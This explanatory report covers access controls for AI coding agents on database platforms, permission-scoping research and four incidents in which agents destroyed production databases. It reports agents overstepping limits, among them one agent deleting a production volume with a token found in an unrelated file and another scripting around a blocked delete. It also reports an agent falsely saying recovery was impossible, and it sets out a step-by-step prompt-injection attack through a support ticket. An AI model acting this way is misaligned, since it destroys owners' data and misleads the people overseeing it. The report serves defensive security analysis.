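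Previously, write access to either kind of branch was enough to merge, according to *Merges a database branch*, a page in the copy of Supabase's API reference that the social-media company Snap hosts. A token meant only for development could therefore change the live system. Firerun's *Supabase Branch Merges Now Fail With Development-Only Tokens* (2026) reports that Supabase closed this gap on 12 November, about five weeks after the general release of scoped tokens, and announced the change four days later.

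The rule applies only to merging, so if the same token also allowed migrations on the production project, the agent could change production directly. The token doesn't protect colleagues' work either, since the permission covers development branches the agent didn't create. An agent told to tidy up could delete a branch that somebody else was still using.

Merging the finished change currently requires a token with general write access to production branches, which also allows resetting them. Supabase plans a separate permission for merging alone. Until that is available, Firerun recommends storing the token where only the automated merge job can read it. But if that job merges whatever the agent submits, the agent's mistakes will still reach production. The developer would still need a person, or at least a good set of tests, to check the agent's changes before the job merges them.

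### Railway's and Neon's credentials

Railway has four ways to authorise a program: the account and project tokens described earlier, a workspace token that gives access to one team's projects, and OAuth, intended for applications that act on behalf of a user. Railway tells customers to choose the narrowest token that does the job, which for an agent working on staging is a project token for the staging environment.

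Neon has three kinds of API key. A personal key has the same access as its owner, an organisation key gives administrator access to every project in the organisation, and a project-scoped key covers one project. Neon's command-line program can create an organisation key with the option `--org-id`. Neon warns that this option does not restrict the key's access, since the key also reaches projects that the organisation creates later.

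| Provider | Broadest credential | Narrowest long-term credential | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway | Everything in the account | One environment in one project | One hour for OAuth access tokens |
| Neon | Everything in the account | One project | None for API keys |
| Supabase | Everything in the account, including future projects | Chosen permissions on chosen projects | Up to a year for scoped tokens |

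In August, Neon (2026) described project-scoped keys as "safe to hand to an agent". Such a key can't affect the customer's other projects or delete its own project, but according to Neon's documentation it can change and delete everything inside that project, including production data if it is kept there. A customer who keeps production and test branches in one project, as Neon's branching encourages, therefore gets much less protection than one who puts them in separate projects.

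Only an organisation's administrators can create project-scoped keys. Other developers have to use personal keys, which have the same access as their owners. In August, Neon extended per-project permissions to all organisations, so any administrator can now limit a contractor, and therefore the contractor's personal key, to one project.

Neon's MCP server has read-only, single-project and tool-group settings much like Supabase's. Unlike Supabase's, it also lets a customer choose the Postgres role that its SQL tools use. By default, the tools connect as the database owner, but if the customer names a role, every query runs with that role's permissions. For example, an administrator could create a role called `app_reader` that can read only the orders table.

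An agent connected through this role can't read the customers table or delete an order, whatever SQL it writes. Neon also removes the tool that returns the database's connection details, because the agent could use them to log in as someone else.

A role created in Neon's web console belongs to a group called `neon_superuser`, which can read all the data, so giving the agent such a role wouldn't limit what it can read. A role also affects only SQL, so the agent could still delete a branch with another tool unless the customer turns on read-only mode.

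### How the limits combine

An agent's request has to satisfy every limit on its route. For a query sent through a provider's MCP server, the permitted actions are those that all four of these allow:

**token scope ∩ owner's role ∩ exposed tools ∩ database permissions**

The symbol ∩ means overlap, so if any one of the four excludes an action, the agent can't perform it that way. Adding a limit can only reduce what the agent can do, and a token with broad permissions doesn't give the agent access that the token's owner lacks. For example, when an application asks Railway for administrator access on behalf of an ordinary member, Railway grants only a member's access.

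But not every route passes through all four. Suppose the owner of a Supabase organisation creates a scoped token for the shop's project, with read-only access to the database and write access to project settings so that the agent can pause the project at night. The agent can use the MCP server, but it also has a command line from which it can read the token.

| What the agent tries | Token | Owner's role | Tools | Database | Result |
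|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read orders with `execute_sql` | Allows | Allows | Available | Allows | Succeeds |
| Delete orders with `execute_sql` | Read-only | Allows | Available | Read-only | Fails |
| Delete the project through the MCP server | Allows | Allows | No such tool | Not involved | Fails |
| Delete the project by calling the API | Allows | Allows | Not involved | Not involved | Succeeds |

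The agent can't delete a single order through the server, but it can delete the whole project by calling the API directly. That route has neither of the safeguards that stopped the smaller deletion.

Each additional credential an agent can reach can expand what it is able to do. If the developer's `.env` file also contains the production database password, the agent can connect to Postgres directly, bypassing the limits set by the token and the list of tools. Only the permissions of that database user then restrict it. A security review therefore has to start with the credentials on the machine and check what each one allows, because the agent's official settings won't show this access.

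Snowflake, which hosts databases for analysing large amounts of data, now lets administrators limit the privileges available to agents. An agent that acts for a Snowflake user normally inherits all of the user's privileges. If an administrator has set a limit, then while an agent is active the session has only the privileges that both the user's roles and the limit allow. Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents (General availability)* (2026) dates the general release to 3 September.

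In one of Snowflake's examples, agents can read every database their users can, but can write only to a shared test database and to each user's personal one. An engineer who can write to production by hand therefore can't do so through an agent. The agent can't remove this restriction from within the session. This approach avoids a common difficulty with scoped tokens, which is having to create the right one for each task.

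Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents* documents remaining gaps in the ceiling. Some stored procedures (programs saved in the database) run with their owner's permissions instead of the caller's. If the ceiling lets a read-only agent run one of these, the procedure can still change tables. Blocking an administrator role can also leave its privileges in place, because another of the user's roles may inherit them.

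### Agents that act for an app's customers

The controls above protect developers from their own agents. An app whose customers use agents must also restrict each agent to one customer's data, even if that customer tries to access another's.

Google Cloud's *Best practices for securing agent interactions with Model Context Protocol* gives the example of a chat agent that looks up orders. The agent has permission to read the whole orders table but is instructed to show users only their own orders. A malicious user may be able to persuade it to show other people's orders. The attack can also come from text in the data that the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. Researchers demonstrated a prompt injection attack against Supabase's MCP server in 2025.

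Google recommends replacing a general SQL tool with a narrow one, such as `lookup_active_order`. The application supplies the user's identity, so the agent can look up only that user's active order.

Supabase puts the same restriction in the database. Its main MCP server acts with a developer's permissions, and the company tells developers not to give customers access to it. *Give your Supabase app its own MCP server* (Barroso, Richardson and Fletcher, October 2026) describes how developers can build a separate server for their app. A customer connects an agent such as ChatGPT or Claude, signs in with their existing app account, and approves the connection on a consent page. Supabase then issues a token for that customer, which the agent's program sends with each call.

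The app's server runs each query as the signed-in customer, so Postgres applies its row-level security rules. Barroso and colleagues show a tool that fetches up to 20 unfinished tasks. Its query doesn't mention the customer, but if the rules allow people to read only their own tasks, Postgres returns only that customer's tasks. The server doesn't need the service role key, a Supabase credential that bypasses these rules.

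Row-level security is safer than Google's narrow tool in one respect, because the database still filters by customer if a developer forgets to do so in the tool's code. Google's guide similarly argues for database permissions as a second limit. But row-level security protects customers only if the developer has written correct rules, and a table without rules may be open to everyone.

The rules also don't distinguish a customer from the customer's agent. If customers may delete their own tasks, and the app offers a tool for this, an agent can delete all of a customer's tasks by mistake. The harm is limited to that customer's data, but this limit matters more to the app's owner than to the customer. The code that the tool calls also has to include any checks that depend on more than ownership, such as whether a manager has approved an expense. Barroso and colleagues advise developers to use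 the same function for these checks as the rest of the app.

### Identities for agents

Most agents borrow a person's identity. This makes their mistakes harder to trace, just as it makes usage figures for agents unreliable.

Google Cloud advises customers to give each agent its own service account (an identity for a program) with only the roles the agent needs. If an agent reads sensitive data and writes logs, Google suggests two accounts, so that neither has both kinds of access. Because agents don't share accounts, an owner can shut off the account of one that misbehaves without disrupting people or other agents, and the logs show which agent acted. Google doesn't record every read and write by default, though, so customers have to turn on those logs themselves.

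A separate identity works well for an agent that runs on its own, such as one that checks a database every night, but less well for an agent that works for many people, because it would need enough access for all of them. Snowflake's *Agent identity* gives agents that run on their own a special type of user. An agent that works for a person uses that person's identity, but Snowflake marks the session as an agent's. Query logs then record the kind of agent involved, and administrators can hide sensitive columns whenever an agent is active.

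Snowflake adds this mark automatically for its own agents and MCP servers. But if an outside agent signs in with only a token that a user created for programs, Snowflake treats the session as an ordinary one, and the administrator's limit on agents doesn't apply. An agent that finds such a token in a file would have all the access the token allows, which is roughly what happened at Railway.

Supabase and Neon customers can create a separate token or key for each agent, name it after its purpose, and revoke one agent's access without affecting the others. Neon also lists when each key was last used and from what IP address. But an agent using a personal token still acts as the person who created the token.

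### Full-access tokens that still work

Supabase now creates scoped tokens by default in its dashboard, which is an improvement because customers rarely change default settings. But it didn't revoke any full-access tokens when it introduced scoped ones, and developers can still create more. Supabase points out that a full-access token created a year ago can reach a project created today. The new merge rule doesn't apply to full-access tokens, so an agent with an old one can still merge into production.

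Other providers have been similarly cautious. Turso has deprecated tokens that work across all of a user's organisations and plans to remove the option, but existing tokens still work. Vercel, a web hosting company, has added tokens limited to one project. Providers understandably don't cancel old tokens at once, because deployment scripts that depend on them would fail without warning, possibly during a release.

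Long credential lifetimes prolong the problem. A Supabase token created today with the longest expiry will work until December 2027, and a Neon key will work until someone revokes it. Many of the other limits are optional too, including read-only mode, single-project access, restricted Postgres roles and Snowflake's ceiling. Developers who connect an agent in a hurry will probably skip most of them.

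A scoped token restricts an agent only if the agent can't use broader credentials. A developer might give an agent a new token for one project but leave an older full-access token in a configuration file in case a script still needs it. If the agent can read that file, it can still do everything the older token allows.

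## Tests of access controls: hostile text and permissions set per task

An access token limits what an agent can do, but it doesn't stop outsiders from influencing the agent. In 2025, security researchers showed that an outsider could direct a developer's agent by writing to a database that the agent would later read. A narrower token reduces the harm from such an attack, but someone has to decide how narrow it should be. In 2026, a researcher tested whether a small AI model could make that decision for each task.

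### The support-ticket attack

In July 2025 the security research group General Analysis published a demonstration against Supabase's MCP server. It involved a company that keeps its customers' support tickets in a Supabase database, and it worked like this:

1. The attacker files a ticket, as any customer could, and includes instructions addressed to a coding agent.
2. A developer asks the agent in Cursor to list the latest tickets.
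3. The agent queries the tickets table and receives the attacker's text along with everyone else's.
4. The agent follows the instructions. It reads a private table of access tokens and adds the contents to the ticket as a new message.
5. The attacker opens the ticket and reads the message.

The developer's request was harmless, and the developer's credentials allowed every query the agent ran. Simon Willison (2025) pointed out in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* that the agent was using the service role, which bypasses row-level security.

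The demonstration showed that this set-up could leak data, but not how often an agent would obey such a ticket or how many customers were exposed. According to Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025), no leak of a customer's data through MCP had been reported. That is only mildly reassuring, because a successful theft might leave no trace except a strange message in a support ticket.

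### Willison's three conditions

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, written three weeks before his piece on Supabase, Willison (2025) described the conditions that make this kind of theft possible. The agent has access to private data, it reads text that an attacker can influence, and it can send information out. Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that meets all three conditions.

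The attack works because a language model receives the user's request and the retrieved text as one sequence, and can't reliably tell which sentences came from the developer and which from a ticket. Companies sell filters that they say catch, for example, 95% of attacks, but Willison considers that rate a failing grade in security. If each hostile ticket had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who filed 20 would have a 64% chance of at least one success.

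The safer approach is to remove one of the conditions. Supabase's main controls do this only partly:

| Control | Private data | Attacker's text | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode | Remains | Remains | Closes the route through the database |
| Project scoping | Limits it to one project | Remains | Remains |
| Row-level security | Limits it, unless the credential bypasses the rules | Usually remains | May limit where the agent can write |

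Read-only mode would have stopped the demonstration at step 4, because the agent couldn't have added the message. But many coding agents can also open web pages or run commands, and they could send data to an attacker either way. Willison still saw "enormous risk" in a read-only connection.

Project scoping wouldn't have helped, since the tickets and the access tokens were in the same project.

Row-level security could have hidden the access tokens if the agent had connected as a user subject to the rules. Supabase disputed the claim that MCP bypasses this protection, writing that the rules "remain fully enforced", but conceded that the server in the demonstration had higher privileges. Both descriptions are defensible, but the developer's data was still exposed. Even with suitable rules, an agent that helps support staff needs to read many customers' tickets and could copy one customer's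 private details into another's ticket.

None of the three controls removes the attacker's text, because the developer wants the agent to read the tickets.

### Supabase's response

Supabase first tried to make agents less likely to obey hostile text. Its server wraps query results in a warning not to follow commands found in the data, and the company tested this on weaker models, which are easier to trick. Supabase also experimented with AI classifiers that look for dangerous content. It reported that these measures reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it, and concluded that developers should never connect agents directly to production data.

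That advice would work if people followed it, but the same post acknowledges that many people who vibe-code apps have no staging database and develop directly on production.

For companies that control the whole system, Supabase suggested a design called CaMeL, which uses two models. One reads untrusted text but can't control what happens next, and the other plans the work without reading that text. A hostile ticket could still make the first model write a misleading summary, but that model couldn't choose which tools to call. Connecting Cursor to a database doesn't provide this separation.

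Supabase also told developers to keep approving each tool call by hand, while warning that they would tire of it. Later evidence suggests manual approval is a weak safeguard. An August 2026 entry in Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a study Anthropic published of 1,053 paid testers using a coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. People may be more careful with their own company's database than in a paid test. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was promoting an alternative to manual approval.

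### What has changed since 2025

In its September 2025 post, Supabase promised tokens with narrower permissions, and it made them available to everyone almost 13 months later. An agent can now call `execute_sql` with a token that has only read access to the database, which should block the message in step 4. But the token's permissions apply to the database as a whole, so a developer who wants to allow access to the tickets table but not the table of access tokens has to set that restriction in Postgres.

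Supabase also promised a "production mode" that would lock down riskier behaviour in projects with real customer data, but its changelog for January to early October 2026 has no entry for it. Supabase fills in the settings for read-only mode and project scoping when a developer copies the server's address from the dashboard, but the plain address in its GitHub instructions includes neither setting.

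The models may have improved more than the permissions. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack Claude Code in auto mode, where automated checks replace most requests for approval. The testers used 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, and none of their 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. The 2025 attack would probably fail against these models.

If the 720 attempts were independent, the result would suggest a true success rate below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. But the testers reused each scenario, and a model that resists a scenario once will probably resist it again. If each scenario counts only once, the upper limit rises to about 4%. Neither figure covers attack methods that the testers didn't try. Willison wants independent confirmation and doubts that auto mode could detect a software package that looks like a normal part of a project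 but steals data.

Auto mode would also have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's comparison with the human testers. That is far fewer than the testers let through, but a company with a valuable production database still has good reason to limit what its agent can reach.

### Predicting the permissions for each task

Developers could give an agent a new token for every task, but choosing the permissions each time would be tedious. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested whether a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, could choose them. Before the agent starts, the classifier uses the task description to predict which permissions the agent will need.

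This timing helps against hostile text. If a developer asks an agent to list tickets, the classifier can grant read-only access before the agent opens any of them. An instruction inside a ticket can't change those permissions afterwards. But if somebody pastes a hostile ticket into the task description, the classifier reads the attacker's text too and may grant too much access.

Noyan used 600 artificial tasks from six departments of an invented company. Each task had a list of the permissions it needed, chosen from 15, and independent expert labelling matched these lists almost perfectly. The main classifier was RoBERTa-large, a language model small enough for a company to run itself. Noyan trained it on 500 tasks, which took about 14 minutes, and tested it on the other 100. Noyan compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, which was given only a list of permissions and six examples, and with a simple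 baseline model based on word frequencies.

| Classifier | Tasks with at least one unnecessary permission | Tasks missing a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |
| Word-frequency model | 33% | 43% |

Granting an unnecessary permission does no harm unless the agent misuses it, but withholding a necessary one stops the work immediately. At a company that runs 1,000 agent tasks a day, RoBERTa-large's error rate would leave about 210 of them waiting for somebody to grant more access. After a few days, the staff might well go back to using one broad token.

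For both models, requiring more confidence before granting a permission reduced incorrect grants but left more tasks without a permission they needed. Before the experiment, Noyan set two requirements for practical use: a model had to leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a needed permission, and its precision had to be at least 0.90. Precision here is the share of granted permissions that were correct, averaged across permission types. No setting met both requirements. At its strictest setting, RoBERTa-large reached a precision of 0.94 but left 27% of tasks without a needed permission.

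The error rates are also imprecise because the test used only 100 tasks. The 23% figure is compatible with a true rate from about 16% to 32%.

The paper's most favourable result is a reduction of 84.4% in the "attack surface". Noyan gave each permission between one and three points for risk, so an agent with all 15 permissions has 31 points, and measured how many points each method removed. Fixed limits for each department removed 27.9% of the points, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. The comparison shows how much broader a department's permissions are than a typical task requires. But the measure also counts permissions that the classifier removed by mistake, so an agent with no permissions would score 100%.

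### Rules against dangerous combinations

Noyan added fixed rules based on the same idea as Willison's three conditions. One rule stops an agent that can read the database from making web requests, except in the data department, where company policy allows both.

These rules had no effect when the classifier was working, because it never granted a forbidden combination. Noyan then removed the classifier to see what the rules would do if an attacker bypassed it. They reduced the risk score by between 11.5% and 13.6% in three departments and did nothing in the other three. They also blocked 57 legitimate tasks, including 31% of the data department's. All but one of the 57 didn't need both of the permissions that triggered the rule, but the rule blocked them because the department as a whole had both.

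Noyan suggests checking the combination while the agent works. The agent would then lose web access for the rest of the task only after it has read the database. Noyan hasn't tested this version, and it wouldn't have stopped the Supabase attack, in which the agent sent the data out through the database itself, without making a web request.

At the recommended setting, a quarter of the permissions that RoBERTa-large granted unnecessarily were for reading the database, more than any other kind. Noyan thinks a better classifier wouldn't help much, because one permission covers both harmless and sensitive data, and proposes splitting that permission by how sensitive the data is. Supabase's single permission for the whole database has the same limitation.

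### AC4A and permissions on individual resources

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a system with much finer permissions. Each permission combines an action with a particular resource, such as reading the calendar for June 2026. Resources form a hierarchy, so permission to read a year's calendar includes all its months.

When an agent calls an application's API, AC4A intercepts the call and works out which permissions it needs. It then subtracts the ones the agent has:

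**needed − granted = remaining**

AC4A allows a call only if the agent has permission for everything it requests. For example, if an agent with permission to read January's events asks for events from 1 January to 15 February, AC4A refuses the call because the agent lacks permission for the first half of February. The user can see which permission was missing and decide whether to grant it. For agents that use a web browser, AC4A covers the forbidden parts of a page before the agent sees it.

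The researchers tried this with a game and a flight booking that involved a calendar, a travel site and a payment wallet. An agent with permission to read June's calendar couldn't read July's or add an event in June. It could search for flights but couldn't book one until the user approved that flight. It then needed separate permission to read the credit card.

These trials show that the system can enforce permissions as designed, but Sharma and Grossman deliberately triggered many of the refusals and reported no error rates. The trials also don't show how often ordinary users would grant the right permissions or how many extra requests they would have to answer.

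AC4A also depends on a hand-written list that connects each API call or part of a web page to a resource. If a developer connects a call to the wrong resource, AC4A will enforce the wrong limit. On web pages, anything missing from the list stays visible. Permissions last until somebody removes them, so an agent allowed to change one event could later delete another event on the same day.

Postgres roles already provide limits like these for SQL, so AC4A might be more useful on the control plane, where it could treat each storage volume as a separate resource. A user could then let an agent delete a staging volume but not the production one. But an agent might bypass AC4A, just as it can bypass a tool server, unless the provider built the same check into its API.

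### Real tasks

AC4A enforces permissions but doesn't determine what they should be. In one of its modes, an AI model infers missing permissions and grants them automatically, which Sharma and Grossman describe as "not secure at all" beyond keeping a record. Noyan's classifier chooses permissions, but they are too broad to separate one table or volume from another. Neither paper tests combining the two, which seems natural, although a classifier choosing among thousands of individual resources would have many more ways to be wrong than one choosing among 15 permissions.

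Real requests are also less specific than Noyan's test descriptions, each of which contained enough information for a labeller to list the permissions in advance. A developer may write only "clean up staging" and leave the agent to discover what that involves.

All of Noyan's tasks were legitimate, so the error rates don't measure how well the classifier would perform against somebody trying to fool it. Noyan plans to test it with hostile task descriptions, and to test the rules on dangerous combinations with a live agent.

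## Incident reports: what destroyed the data and what brought it back

Between July 2025 and July 2026, coding agents destroyed four live databases in incidents that drew wide attention. No attacker was involved, and each agent was doing ordinary development work with access that also covered production. The owners seem to have recovered all the data in three cases and most of it in the other. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) observe in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* that, in the three earlier cases, the agents' instructions didn't stop them and the data came back from a layer the agents couldn't reach.

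### SaaStr's app on Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, spent more than 100 hours over nine days building an app with Replit's agent. He declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing. According to SaaStr, the agent kept making changes despite eleven warnings in capital letters. After some queries returned no results, it ran commands that deleted 1,206 records about executives and at least 1,196 about companies.

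Replit used one database for previews, tests and the live app, as heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports, so an agent that could build an app could also delete its data without looking for a credential. SaaStr hadn't realised that the database was shared. The Stack (2025) considers "production" a rather grand word for a quickly made project and notes that Lemkin didn't publish the exact prompts. This is fair reason to doubt how serious the loss was, but other Replit apps with real customers had the same weakness.

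The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Fortune (2025) writes that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while Lemkin credits Replit's rollback in a post that LatestLY (2025) reproduces. Both accounts are probably right, if "manually" means without the agent's help. Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback feature, but a user who trusted the agent might never have tried it.

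Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced on 20 July that the company had started giving apps separate development and production databases. Replit also gave the agent access to its documentation, so it could describe recovery options correctly, and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything. Separating the databases is the most important change for containment, because it works even if the agent ignores a freeze.

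Published apps now have separate development and production databases as standard, according to Replit's documentation. Publishing still applies structural changes from the development database to the production one, so a column that an agent drops while building could presumably disappear from the live app too. To restore a scheduled backup, a user has to type "restore". Replit keeps the data that the backup replaces, but the user needs the support team's help to recover it.

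### DataTalks.Club on Amazon, February 2026

DataTalks.Club offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, kept two and a half years of students' homework and projects in a database on Amazon Web Services. He managed the servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform keeps a state file listing the resources it has created, and the command `terraform destroy` deletes everything on that list.

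Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, describes asking Claude Code to set up a second website. The agent recommended keeping the new site separate. Grigorev put both in one Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. On the evening of 26 February, this happened:

1. Grigorev was working on a new computer that didn't have the state file, so Terraform treated the existing servers as missing and began to create new ones.
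2. Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. Grigorev copied the old state file over in an archive, for comparison. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current file.
4. The agent suggested `terraform destroy` as a simpler way to remove the duplicates. Grigorev saw this and let it run.
5. Terraform deleted everything in the old file, which listed the production system.

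In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev recalls telling the agent "this is production, don't touch it" and asking to see a list before any deletion. The agent had access to the production account and was running with approval prompts turned off. An approval prompt might not have helped, though, because Grigorev knew about the final command and thought it was a good idea. The command would have been harmless if the state file had been in place, as Grigorev believed it was.

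The command removed the database, its private network, the load balancers and the automated snapshots. AWS support told Grigorev that the deletion request had explicitly included the snapshots. Grigorev paid for faster support, which added about 10% to the monthly bill, and within an hour AWS found a snapshot that customers can't see. AWS restored the database from it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows. If that snapshot was the nightly one from 2 a.m., up to 21 hours of submissions would have been missing, but Grigorev doesn't mention any loss.

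Grigorev lists no changes by Amazon. AWS already offered deletion protection, but Grigorev turned it on only after the incident. Grigorev also moved the state file to shared online storage, set up backups outside Terraform and stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. Every night, a program now builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a query to check that it works.

Grigorev accepts the blame but also concludes that an agent shouldn't have any route to production. In the interview, Grigorev describes another agent that was blocked from running a delete command and wrote a Python script to do the same thing.

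### PocketOS on Railway, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account of the deletion. Cursor's agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when it found a credential that didn't match. On its own initiative, it deleted a storage volume to solve the problem.

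The agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom web domains, but it gave access to the whole Railway account. The agent used it to send a single `volumeDelete` request. Nine seconds later, the production database was gone, along with the backups on the same volume.

PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules. One apparently prohibited guessing, and another prohibited destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. The rules that Crane quotes don't mention storage volumes, although a careful developer would surely have applied them to a database. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. This "confession", which news reports emphasized, is weak evidence about the cause, because a model asked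 to explain itself generates a plausible answer from the conversation so far.

PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy of its data. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from card payments, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had joined in the previous three months were still being billed but no longer had accounts.

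### Two days, 30 hours or 30 minutes

Published accounts disagree about when the deletion happened and how long the recovery took. Crane's post of Saturday 25 April puts the deletion on Friday afternoon, which was 24 April. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, calls Sunday "the day after the initial incident", but Sunday was two days after. Crane announced the recovery on Sunday 26 April. The copy of that announcement in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) is dated 27 April, probably because of a time-zone difference.

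PocketOS therefore waited about two days for its data. Crane had been waiting 30 hours, the often-quoted figure, when the post went up. The restoration took 30 minutes once Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, were in contact, a figure both mention.

It isn't clear why that contact took so long. Crane reports alerting Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion and getting the reply "That 1000% shouldn't be possible." But after the recovery, Crane wrote that Cooper had stepped in the moment he found out. The restoration itself was quick, so most of the delay came from reaching somebody who could restore the data.

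Railway had copies that the agent's token couldn't destroy. Abdelwahab cites the company's offsite disaster backups and explains that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable in the dashboard. He doesn't specify which copy Railway used, but the company restored all of the data.

### How Railway made API deletions reversible

Railway already held volumes deleted in its dashboard in a 48-hour queue and emailed customers a link to restore them, but volumes deleted through the API skipped the queue.

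Railway's staff knew about this difference. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer found two volumes attached to the same Postgres service and deleted the wrong one through the API. In *Postgress volume lost*, the customer (antjanlaban, 2026) asked for any surviving copy. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, as the API documentation stated, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

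After the PocketOS incident, Railway applied the 48-hour delay to all deletions through the API and delayed the deletion of backups. Railway still accepts a `volumeDelete` request from an agent with a valid token, but the owner can undo the deletion. Existing deployment scripts also keep working, whereas a new confirmation step could have broken them.

Soft deletion only helps if somebody notices the deletion in time. Crane noticed within minutes and could have recovered the volume without waiting for Railway. But if an agent deletes a volume on Friday afternoon and nobody looks until Monday, the 48 hours will have passed.

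It also doesn't protect data that an agent destroys inside a volume that still exists. In *Volume accidentally overwritten*, posted on 14 April, mihaelgirotto01-ai (2026) asked Railway to recover three months of production data. Railway's support bot replied that Railway had no infrastructure-level snapshots beyond the backups customers configure. This is hard to reconcile with Abdelwahab's statement two weeks later that Railway keeps disaster backups for everyone. The bot may have been wrong, or Railway may not have intended those backups for customers' mistakes.

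Another customer, docrocket-mad, cited Abdelwahab's post when asking for the same help in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. docrocket-mad had deleted a production schema with SQL, which the new delay doesn't cover. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views, so other customers can't assume Railway would give their cases the same attention.

### Who was responsible for the PocketOS deletion

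Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway, but thought Railway's failures were arguably worse because they were built into its platform. One complaint was that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed but that Railway hadn't made that option obvious.

Railway was right about environments, since a token restricted to staging would have prevented this deletion. Crane seems to have been mostly right about operations, because Railway's account, workspace and project tokens limit where a program can act but not what it can do there. PocketOS needed a token to manage domains, presumably for its live service. Even if it had chosen one limited to production, the agent could probably still have deleted the production volume.

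Crane also objected that Railway stored backups on the same volume they were meant to protect. Railway had disclosed this in documentation that Crane quotes, which warns that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", but calling these copies backups could easily mislead a customer. A recent copy stored elsewhere would have spared PocketOS most of the disruption.

Many people online blamed Crane, according to an article on the French site Numerama headlined *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault") (Baba Aissa, 2026). Critics argued that PocketOS shouldn't have left a powerful token where an agent could read it or relied on such poor backups. Crane had addressed the first point in the original post, writing that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do. Some critics found this unconvincing, because a customer who is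 never asked to choose a token's permissions has little reason to assume that it has limits.

Cooper described the cause as a "rogue customer AI" that used a fully privileged token to call a legacy endpoint, an old part of the API. That description is a little too favourable to Railway, because one of its employees had presented immediate deletion as normal behaviour earlier that month.

Cursor's documentation advertised guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production systems, and Crane argued that they had failed. Crane also cited an earlier case in which a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in its planning mode. Tom's Hardware found no public response from Cursor or Anthropic.

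These criticisms are compatible. PocketOS could have avoided the loss by storing its token and backups differently, but Railway's change also protects other customers who make a similar mistake.

Crane asked for more than Railway announced, including a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. Crane suggested making the user type the volume's name, or requiring approval by text message or email. An agent could probably look up the name and type it, so approval by text or email would be safer, as long as the agent can't read those messages.

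### A Supabase database and a Prisma setting, July 2026

The fourth database belonged to a developer's personal web project on Supabase. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the deletion to 28 July. One report collected there gives early August, which can't be right because other reports of the deletion had appeared by 30 July.

A developer gave Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, access to the production database and asked it to repair the project's structure and content. According to *What Happens When You Let an AI Touch Production* (2026), an article from the security company Secure.com, the agent could run any command it needed. No published instruction prohibited it from changing production. About ten minutes later, every table was empty or missing.

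The cause was a setting in Prisma's tools for changing a database's structure. To plan a change, older versions of Prisma replay all the project's previous migrations in a disposable "shadow database" and inspect the result. Prisma wipes this database at the start of every run, without a confirmation prompt. It usually creates the shadow database itself, but many hosted providers don't allow that, so the user has to supply the address of one.

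The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command for comparing two versions of a database's structure, and supplied the production database's address as the shadow database. Prisma dropped all 22 tables and rebuilt the structure, without the data, from the project's migration files. Those files were out of date, so a couple of tables weren't recreated at all. About 130 records of software tools and 21 saved comparisons disappeared.

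The agent noticed the damage and reported it at once, unlike the one at Replit. Backups saved only part of the data, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) on the Russian site SecurityLab. The developer was able to recreate much of the rest because the site's content could be written again, which wouldn't be true of customers' orders.

No account mentions a change by Supabase. Since version 6.15, Prisma had blocked agents from running its most destructive commands until a person explicitly agreed. Eleven days before the deletion, it extended this check to a command that changes a database directly and can discard data. Neither version of the check stopped `migrate diff`, which is safe when used with a real shadow database.

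Prisma 8, then close to its first release candidate, removes the shadow database. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that Prisma 8 plans a migration by comparing two saved descriptions of the database's structure, without connecting to any database. It also has no command for resetting a database, and it won't run a migration unless the database is in the state the migration was planned for. Prisma was already developing this version before the incident, and Madden's post promotes it, but the new design would have prevented this mistake.

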